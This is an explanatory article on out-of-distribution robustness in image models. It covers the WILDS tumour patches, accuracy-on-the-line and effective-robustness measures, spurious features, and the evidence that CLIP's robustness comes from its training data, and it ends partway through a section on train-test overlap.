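# Where Out-of-Distribution Robustness Comes From, and How to Test Claims of Robustness by Design

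## What is out-of-distribution robustness, and where could it come from?

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working on inputs unlike those in its training data. A model learns from a fixed collection of examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. In use, it receives inputs involving different cameras, patients or weather, and its accuracy often falls, sometimes steeply. Research on robustness tries to explain and reduce this drop.

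Tumour detection is a well-studied case. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes about 450,000 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The researchers trained a standard image network on patches from three of the hospitals, and it classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals correctly. Its accuracy fell to 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which they chose because its slides looked the most distinctive. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

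To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were just harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a single slide closed about half the gap. The main suspected cause is staining, because laboratories dye tissue before scanning it and the shades differ. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), patches from one hospital look pink and patches from another look purple. If the hospital with pink patches supplied mostly healthy tissue, a network could learn the colour instead of the disease. Colour would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

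The reference distribution is the kind of data a model trains on for its task, which in this example is patches from the first three hospitals. A shifted distribution is test data that differ systematically from the reference distribution, such as the fifth hospital's patches. The deployment distribution is the data the system receives in use. For a commercial tumour detector, that includes data from every hospital that buys it, some with scanners not yet on the market, so developers know the deployment distribution only in part.

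The drop in performance after a shift varies a good deal. A similar network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) scored 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen ones. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network on one Dutch hospital, and its AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 at another. AUC here is the chance that the network scores a random tumour patch above a random healthy one (guessing would give 0.5). Because AUC measures only ranking, a model with a high AUC can still make poor decisions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest X-ray model at a new hospital still ranked cases of edema (fluid build-up) with an AUC above 0.82, but with its old decision threshold it caught only 0.8% of them, down from 42.4%.

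There is also a selection effect, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the shift hurt performance and left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop. We can learn from their results how much performance can drop under a real shift, but not how often such drops occur.

### What can change between training and use

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes, but the right label y for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a clinic with sicker patients sees more tumours, but the tumours look the same as they do elsewhere. In concept shift, the relation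 between input and label changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper article that is local news in one city and world news in another.

The hospital failure seems to be mostly covariate shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) presents a method for dividing a drop in accuracy among its causes, and on these slides it attributes most of the drop to changed inputs. Label shift plays no part in the WILDS figures because Koh and colleagues balanced every split to half tumour and half normal, though real clinics don't have that balance. Concept shift is a different problem, since a model can handle unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be wrong once the correct answer has changed.

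Researchers also separate shifts by their origin. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and precisely defined, but across the 204 models tested in the paper, robustness to them was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

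Much of the evidence comes from image classification, and from a small family of tests built around one dataset:

- ImageNet is the reference: about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, with a matching test set.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set, collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
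- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-A has unmodified photographs, selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them.
- ObjectNet has household objects against random backgrounds, at odd rotations and from odd viewpoints.
- ImageNet-C has ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, simulated weather or compression damage. It is the only synthetic test in the list.

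### Average and worst-case performance

An average score can hide poor performance on some groups. One satellite-image classifier in WILDS identified land use correctly 55.3% of the time in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues therefore often report the worst group's score next to the average.

Worst-case robustness, a stricter notion, is performance on inputs that an adversary has chosen to cause errors. The tester sets a limit on the changes, such as a maximum amount of blur or colour change, and then searches within it for the alteration that most reduces the model's performance. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, ran this kind of search on tissue images, with changes that could plausibly occur in a clinic. Images from a new hospital also differ from the training data, but nobody has chosen those differences to cause errors.

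Results for one notion don't automatically carry over to the other. A mathematical guarantee against an adversary needs a threat model, a statement of what the adversary may change. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural shift may not imply one. For example, a proof that covers tiny changes to pixels gives little assurance about images from a laboratory that switches dye.

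### What a developer can change

Pre-training means training a network on large, broad data before, and independently of, the task at hand. The alternative is to train from scratch, starting from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers). One way to use a pre-trained network is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on that task. With CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, the developer describes each class in words and the model picks the description that best fits the image.

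With frozen features, the developer keeps the pre-trained weights fixed, runs each image through the network, and trains a small classifier on the numbers it outputs. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, did this with eight pre-trained models on tissue images. Extracting the features took about 15 hours of GPU time, and training 864 small classifiers on them then took under half an hour on one ordinary processor. Such fast training helps explain why the approach is popular.

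Apart from the data, a developer chooses an architecture, an objective and a training recipe. The architecture is the layout of the computation. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into squares and learns how to combine information between them. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, such as the error on class labels or, for CLIP, the mismatch between pictures and their captions. The recipe is everything else about training: the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the schedule, the amount of tuning, and augmentation (randomly altering training images so that the network sees more variety).

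The training recipe can matter a lot, and people tend to overlook it. Pizzochero and Ratti trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, from scratch. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, as a baseline for their own design. The patch count is 34,904 in both papers, so the two groups appear to have tested on the same unseen hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti got an AUC of 0.94, and Siddique and colleagues got 0.74. Pizzochero and Ratti randomly varied brightness and colour during training, whereas Siddique and colleagues only rotated and flipped the patches. Their training hospitals also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to colour variation. But the architecture can't explain the gap, because it was the same in both cases.

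### Broad data or built-in structure

When a model does hold up on shifted data, there are two main candidate explanations.

The first explanation credits generic pre-training. If the training data already include sketches, night scenes and badly framed snapshots, few test images are new in any strong sense. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, are its clearest advocates. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and CLIP loses about 6. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to the diversity of CLIP's training images. Taori and colleagues had earlier measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, and found that more diverse data was the only thing that improved it on several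 natural shifts.

Pizzochero and Ratti provide a little more evidence for the same view. They measured how far each patch from the new hospital lay from its ten nearest training patches in the network's internal representation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical distance was 0.19 for patches the network got wrong and 0.11 for those it got right. The network tended to do better where the new hospital's patches resembled the old one's. This is only one illustrative network, and the distances depend on what it learned.

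The second explanation is purpose-built design, meaning an architecture or training method that developers chose because they expected it to make the model robust. No dataset covers every variation, and if a developer knows in advance that one is irrelevant, it seems wasteful to have a network learn this from millions of examples. Siddique and colleagues applied this reasoning to their model. It converts pixel values into optical density, a physical measure of how much light the tissue absorbs, and compares each colour reading with the average of its own image as well as with the training set. It has 10,550 adjustable parameters, against roughly 11 million in their ResNet18. Trained from scratch, it scored 84.5% and 86.8% at the two unseen hospitals, while the ResNet18 scored 58.9% and 67.6%.

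The baseline was weak, so the win is less decisive than it looks. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network had reached 84.9% at the first hospital, about the same as the special design, although they used that hospital to decide when to stop training, which inflates the figure. At the second hospital their network reached 70.3%, and the special design keeps a clear lead. Siddique and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried four versions of their own model and one of each competitor.

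Both larger training sets and methods designed for robustness have failed in some tests. Some of the models that Taori and colleagues tested had 100 times more training data than usual and gained no robustness from it. Taori and colleagues expected diminishing returns from data and thought that progress would probably need new algorithmic ideas. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that pre-training helps a lot on some shifts and not at all on others. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to handle shifts, and on the tumour data none of them beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital.

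The answer affects where research money should go. If robustness comes mainly from broad data, it makes sense to invest in collecting data and in the computing power to train on it; the pathology models in Koyun's comparison learned from as many as 3.1 million slides. If it comes mainly from structure, a small group can compete, since one training run of the Siddique model takes about two hours on a single GPU. The answer also affects how far to trust a system. Robustness that comes from broad data should last only as long as the deployment distribution resembles something in that data, and outsiders often can't inspect the data to check. Robustness that comes from a known mechanism is easier to reason about, provided the mechanism is the actual cause.

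It is hard to establish what makes a model robust because robust models usually differ from earlier ones in both training and architecture. CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions during training, the use of text descriptions at test time and the training objective. Its most accurate versions were also transformers. The same problem occurs in pathology, where Yajnik and colleagues found that twelve pre-trained models held up better than older convolutional networks. They credit both the diversity of the pre-training and the architecture, but their comparison can't separate the two effects because the pathology models differ from the baselines in both.

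Koh and colleagues anticipated this when they set up the public leaderboard for the tumour data with two tracks. The first requires training from scratch and bans colour-specific tricks, while the second allows pre-trained networks and those tricks. Pre-training data can't explain a lead in the first track, though a better training recipe could.

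## How is robustness told apart from general accuracy?

A model can do well on a shifted test just because it is more accurate in general. A network that recognises more ordinary photographs of dogs will usually recognise more odd ones too, so a high score on shifted data doesn't show that anyone has made it robust. Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the reference test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second does one point better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, while the first model's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust, although anyone choosing a model to use would presumably take the second.

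Researchers usually argued that a method improved robustness by showing that it scored higher on a shifted test. They often overlooked whether the method had improved general accuracy instead. Taori and colleagues examined 204 image models and found that better accuracy on ordinary images explained many of the gains on shifted tests.

### Accuracy on the line

Telling robustness apart from general accuracy requires knowing how much shifted accuracy normally comes with a given reference accuracy. When models are plotted with reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. For the standard ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the line's R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) rounds to 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and is 0.95 on ObjectNet.

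Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern more widely, in over 3,000 trained models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a linear fit between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on a re-collected version had an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. On satellite images from later years, scored by the worst-performing region, the R² was 0.984 across 162 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

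The line usually lies below the diagonal, which means models lose accuracy under the shift, but people don't seem to. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans scored about the same on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so a model with no drop in accuracy is a reasonable ideal.

A straight line fits best after a change of scale. On an ordinary percentage scale the line can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the gain of about 14 points from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the 34-point gain from 50% to 84%. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which has much the same effect.

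Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case where a line has to appear. Two equally common classes form round clouds of data, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(m), where m = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), so m is its accuracy on the probit scale. Now let the shift move the first centre to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, move the other centre to the opposite point, and change the spread to cσ. The probit accuracy on the shifted data is then

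(a/c) · m + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. In d dimensions, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so the second term is close to zero when d is large. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 84% reference accuracy gets about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets about 92%.

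The derivation assumes that Δ is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who picks Δ after seeing the model breaks that assumption. Pre-training can also break it if the extra data contain information about the shift, and the model may then end up above the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs from camera traps, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. They suggest, but didn't test, that pre-training on ImageNet makes a network better at handling varied viewpoints, which would help with camera-trap photographs but not with satellite images, because those are always taken from directly above.

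The clouds of data points also have to keep their shape. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, researchers can measure how far a model sits above it. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

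ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the typical acc₂ of baseline models with a given acc₁. Researchers find β by taking models with no special robustness training, transforming both accuracies, fitting a straight line, and converting the line back into percentages.

If a model scores 75% on ImageNet, the trend predicts a score of about 63% on ImageNet-V2. If the model actually scores 69%, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. Another model might also score 69% on ImageNet-V2 but 81% on ImageNet. Its accuracy drops about as much as an ordinary model's would, so its effective robustness is close to zero.

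Six points would be large by 2020 standards. Among the more accurate models, the stand-out values Taori and colleagues report for networks with extra training data are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. One network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

A model can also be effectively robust and still be a poor choice, since a method might lower accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests and leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. For example, on a test built from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 networks the training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average.

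Fitting the baseline takes some judgement. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines, joined at ResNet-50's accuracy. A single line would have made some models look robust or fragile because of how the photographs were chosen.

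### Models with different training data

The formula assumes that one reference test is fair to every model, which was reasonable when nearly all the models had trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images. With ImageNet as the reference test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line on ImageNet-V2. With the same models and the same shifted test, but held-out YFCC images as the reference test, the ImageNet models came out ahead.

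A model does worse on a reference test unlike its training data. Its low reference score lowers the predicted shifted score, and the model then appears to beat the prediction. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference tests, one for each training set, so that the line becomes a plane:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and x and y are the two reference accuracies. Most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Averaged over four shifted tests, effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 for the YFCC models, and from 6.0 to 0.0 for models trained on 15 million captioned images from another collection, LAION. The plane also fitted much better than the line. In the comparison that included LAION models, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

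Those models helped determine the plane, so a stricter check scores models that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues did this with downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION data. The models' average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

This is a serious problem for the view that CLIP's height above the ImageNet line is a special kind of robustness, but less so for the claim that broad data help. Changing the baseline does not change the CLIP models' accuracy on sketches and paintings, which benefits users either way. Fang and colleagues had already credited CLIP's advantage to its training images, so the two groups agree more than their headline conclusions suggest. Shi and colleagues add that the advantage is about what one would expect from a model that does well on both kinds of reference data.

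The method can also overcorrect. If the LAION test contains drawings, accuracy on it partly measures skill with drawings, so subtracting the predicted score removes some of the robustness under study. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, and they acknowledge that sketches and renditions may be more familiar to models trained on web-scale data. Their method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models.

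### When the line breaks or reverses

For some shifts, no line usefully relates reference accuracy to accuracy under the shift. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on the hospital tumour patches and found that those with about 95% reference accuracy scored from 50% (chance) to 95% at an unseen hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter, but strong augmentation reduced it. A baseline fitted to such data would be of little use, and the scatter may help explain why research groups report such different scores for similar networks on this task.

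The line can also slope downwards. Suppose one animal usually stands on grass and another on sand in the training data, and the backgrounds swap in the shifted data. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the reference test and the worse it does after the shift. This pattern rarely or never appeared in earlier large studies. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that those studies sampled too narrow a set of models.

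Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on the tumour data that differed only in their random starting point. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then trained many more with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Within a single starting network, higher reference accuracy often went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The plotted points then formed a vertical band, like one reported in an earlier study. The trend is easy to miss among the ordinarily trained classifiers because their reference accuracy varied little, but it is much clearer among the diverse ones. Four of five other datasets also showed the inverse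 pattern to some extent, including waterbirds, which tests whether classifiers can tell water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds.

Many developers choose the version of a model with the best reference accuracy, and on data like these they would discard the version that is most accurate under the shift. Effective robustness is also a weaker measure when the line falls, because a developer could raise shifted accuracy just by stopping training earlier, and effective robustness would stay at zero.

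*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that label noise together with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the trend. The paper demonstrates this on coloured handwritten digits and on a version of the satellite data. The satellite models followed the usual rising line when the labels were clean. The line sloped down when the labels were noisy and training continued until the models had fitted even the wrong ones, but stopping training early restored the rising line.

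### Can a test on the line detect spurious features?

Because the line holds so often, some researchers concluded that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the pattern is instead a sign that the benchmarks are flawed.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for the tube will miss untreated patients. If a benchmark took its shifted images from a second hospital where treated patients also have tubes, the shortcut would still work. A model that relied on it more heavily would do better at both hospitals, and the results would stay on the line. To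 expose the shortcut, the shifted data must break the association between tubes and collapsed lungs. An earlier paper from the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the widely used benchmarks they checked still show the line. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes the WILDS satellite data, whose test images come from later years but don't reverse the associations in the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer datasets without the line and look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations.

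Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy hides the patients whom a shortcut harms. They are answering the objection that a feature which keeps predicting the label in new places isn't spurious in any useful sense. For example, if chest tubes accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital, relying on them raises average accuracy everywhere. The team trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used a search procedure, OODSelect, to look for the set of images on which high reference accuracy was most strongly associated with low shifted accuracy.

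On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their reference accuracy across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The overall correlation was positive because accuracy on the remaining images rose so strongly with reference accuracy. The subset wasn't arbitrary, since it contained more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

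A search through tens of thousands of images may always find some set with the desired pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal held even when those models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The search also found little in some datasets. In PACS, a set of photographs and artworks, the largest clearly reversed subset was 250 of 3,929 images. These checks make a fluke unlikely, but they used new models on the same images, and for most datasets nobody can yet say what the selected images have in common. A correlation of −0.60 also gives the direction of a trend but not its size, so it doesn't show how many more of a hospital's patients a "better"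 model would misdiagnose.

The recommendation to prefer datasets without the line also needs some care. The proof shows that a test which exposes spurious features has no line, but a test can lack the line for other reasons. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to images, the line disappeared, though adding noise requires no misleading background or chest tube. A researcher still has to show which association the shifted data break.

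Effective robustness is still a valid measure where the linear trend holds. Miller and colleagues documented exceptions to the trend from the start, and Taori and colleagues warned that other shifts might need other baselines. On ImageNet-V2, the measure shows whether a method does better than ordinary training under that particular shift, but not whether the model would stay accurate if a familiar shortcut stopped working.

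### Four scores for the same two models

Which model looks more robust can depend on the measure. The numbers below are invented, including the trend, under which typical shifted accuracy is 84% for model A and 63% for model B.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy, for comparison | 90% | 75% | – |
| Shifted accuracy | 83% | 67% | A |
| Gap between the two accuracies | 7 points | 8 points | A |
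| Effective robustness | −1 point | +4 points | B |
| Worst-group accuracy on shifted data | 41% | 55% | B |

Shifted accuracy matters most to someone choosing between these models now, if their data resemble the shifted test. When both models were trained on similar data, effective robustness is better for judging whether B's training method is worth copying, which shifted accuracy doesn't show.

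The gap is the least informative of the four. A model with a large gap can still have the best shifted score, as in Taori and colleagues' example, and a model with a small gap can be inaccurate even without the shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, therefore uses two scores. One compares a model with a naive predictor that sees neither the map nor the other road users. The other compares it with the same model trained without the controlled shift, so a model that predicts equally badly in both cases can do well only on this second score.

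Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of groups. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, defines a group as a combination of class and environment, such as water birds on land. Somebody has to define and label the groups before testing, and the score for a small group is noisy. If model A fails on patients without chest tubes and nobody has recorded who had a tube, its worst-group accuracy may still be high.

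## Why do image models trained on web data hold up better on shifted test sets?

For several years before 2021, researchers tried new training methods to make ImageNet models more robust. According to Fang and colleagues, none of them produced a gain on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Then OpenAI released CLIP, which did much better on both without training on ImageNet.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) tested published models on ImageNet and several natural shifts, and calculated what share of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept. A large vision transformer trained on 300 million images scored 85.2% on ImageNet and kept 66% of that accuracy on average across the shifts. A CLIP model of similar design scored only 75.5% on ImageNet but kept 94% of it, which made it much more accurate than the vision transformer under the shifts.

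### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, and training pushes the lists for an image and its own caption to point in the same direction. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, set out the objective. Take a batch of images with their captions, and let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j (1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), divided by a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is

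−ln( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

The fraction is the share of the match that goes to the right caption. If the model can't tell four captions apart, the share is 25% and the loss is 1.39. Raising the share to 90% cuts the loss to 0.11. The full objective averages this loss with the loss for the reverse task, picking the right image for each caption. Researchers call this loss contrastive because it compares each true pair with false ones.

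Training needs no class labels, so OpenAI could use captioned images from all over the web. In zero-shot use, class descriptions such as "an image of a lion" replace the captions.

### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues investigated which of CLIP's new features made it robust. OpenAI's tests had already suggested that architecture and model size made no difference, which left five candidates: data size, data distribution, language in training, language at test time and the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues judged each by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set lies above the trend line for ImageNet models.

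Dataset size was the easiest explanation to rule out, because Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already shown that more data of the same kind raises a model's accuracy on shifted test sets only as much as its gain on the original test set predicts.

To isolate the effect of language in training, Fang and colleagues needed a set of images with both captions and class labels, and none existed. The standard ImageNet release contains no text, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an older release listed 14.2 million web addresses. The team used this list to find Flickr photographs that were also in the standard training set, then fetched their original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs. One photograph labeled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck" and has tags including "lake" and "bird". The text includes the class name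 for 94% of the photographs.

Fang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 image network on these photographs in two ways, as a CLIP model with captions and as an ordinary classifier with labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers also tried starting from the text half of OpenAI's model, which had learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

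One weakness is that the caption-trained model was poor. It scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and scores that close to zero barely distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. A second experiment matters because it used YFCC-15M, a larger set of about 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR model used text only to look up labels.

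To test the role of language at test time, Fang and colleagues reworded the class descriptions in over a hundred ways, including adding random words around the class name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because the accuracy of random guessing doesn't drop under a shift. They also tested the role of the contrastive loss, using three image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet, and all three showed little or no effective robustness.

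The training distribution was the only remaining explanation, and models trained on YFCC held up consistently better on shifted test sets than models trained on ImageNet, so Fang and colleagues concluded that diverse images were the main cause. They ruled out the other explanations carefully, but their experiments don't establish that diversity is the cause, because they changed where the images came from without measuring or varying how diverse they were.

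Later work mostly supports the conclusion about data, but the role of language is less settled. Crabbé and colleagues compared 16 CLIP image networks, trained on six web-scale or Flickr collections, with models trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions. The CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions typically lost more than half their accuracy under shift, as ordinary ImageNet classifiers did. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports that ordinary convolutional classifiers, with labels taken from captions, can be more robust than language-image models trained on the same data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found the opposite in a matched comparison, where CLIP training consistently did better than classifier training. They suspect that richer captions help. If language has an effect of its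 own, whether it helps or hurts seems to depend on the setup.

### Model size and batch size

Feuer and colleagues compared more than 200 published models and identified a longer list of ingredients. They called a model robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Three models met both criteria: one version of CLIP and two similar systems, ALIGN and BASIC. All three combined a contrastive language-image objective, at least 400 million noisily captioned images, a large image network and long training. Very large batches were also common, but their effect was less consistent.

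The three successes share every ingredient, so a survey can't show which ingredient caused their robustness. Requiring 75% accuracy also makes model capacity part of the definition of robustness, because the smaller CLIP networks don't reach that level.

Pairs of models in the same survey are more informative. A CLIP-style ResNet-50 trained on about 12 million web images scored 36.0% on ImageNet and kept 71.5% of that accuracy under shift. OpenAI's ResNet-50, trained on 400 million images, scored 59.8% and kept 70.7%. Training on over thirty times as much data made the model much more accurate but didn't increase the share kept, which fits Fang's account. Larger networks trained on OpenAI's data kept more, up to 94%. But they were also more accurate on ImageNet, and the share kept tends to rise with accuracy even among ordinary models. AlexNet, a network from 2012, kept 32%, while the more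 accurate ResNet-34 kept 42%. Greater capacity therefore clearly helps a developer who wants high accuracy under shift, but the survey doesn't establish that it raises a model above the trend line for ordinary models.

### Diversity or relevance

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that training on a mix of two web collections produces a less robust model than training on the better collection alone. This is evidence that diversity as such does not make models robust.

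In one study, researchers trained CLIP models on six sources, including YFCC, LAION (gathered from across the web), Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps (from 350 Reddit forums). No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on the shifted test set. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not necessarily beat sources with hardly any filtering.

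Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The models fell between the line for YFCC alone and the line for LAION alone, and changing the proportions moved them smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million images from both sources gave the same intermediate result, as did training two models separately, one on each source, and averaging their outputs.

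Training on the mixture gave less robustness than training on the better part alone, even though the mixture was more varied than either part. Robustness apparently depended on how many of the training images were useful for a particular test. The most useful training images for a sketch test are presumably sketches, so it is unclear whether a model that does well after training on them should be called "robust".

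### Removing images that resemble the test

ImageNet-Sketch was designed as a shifted test for models trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and not for models trained on web data, where sketches are common. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers study the problem with versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

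The LAION-400M web collection overlaps with the shifted test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data.

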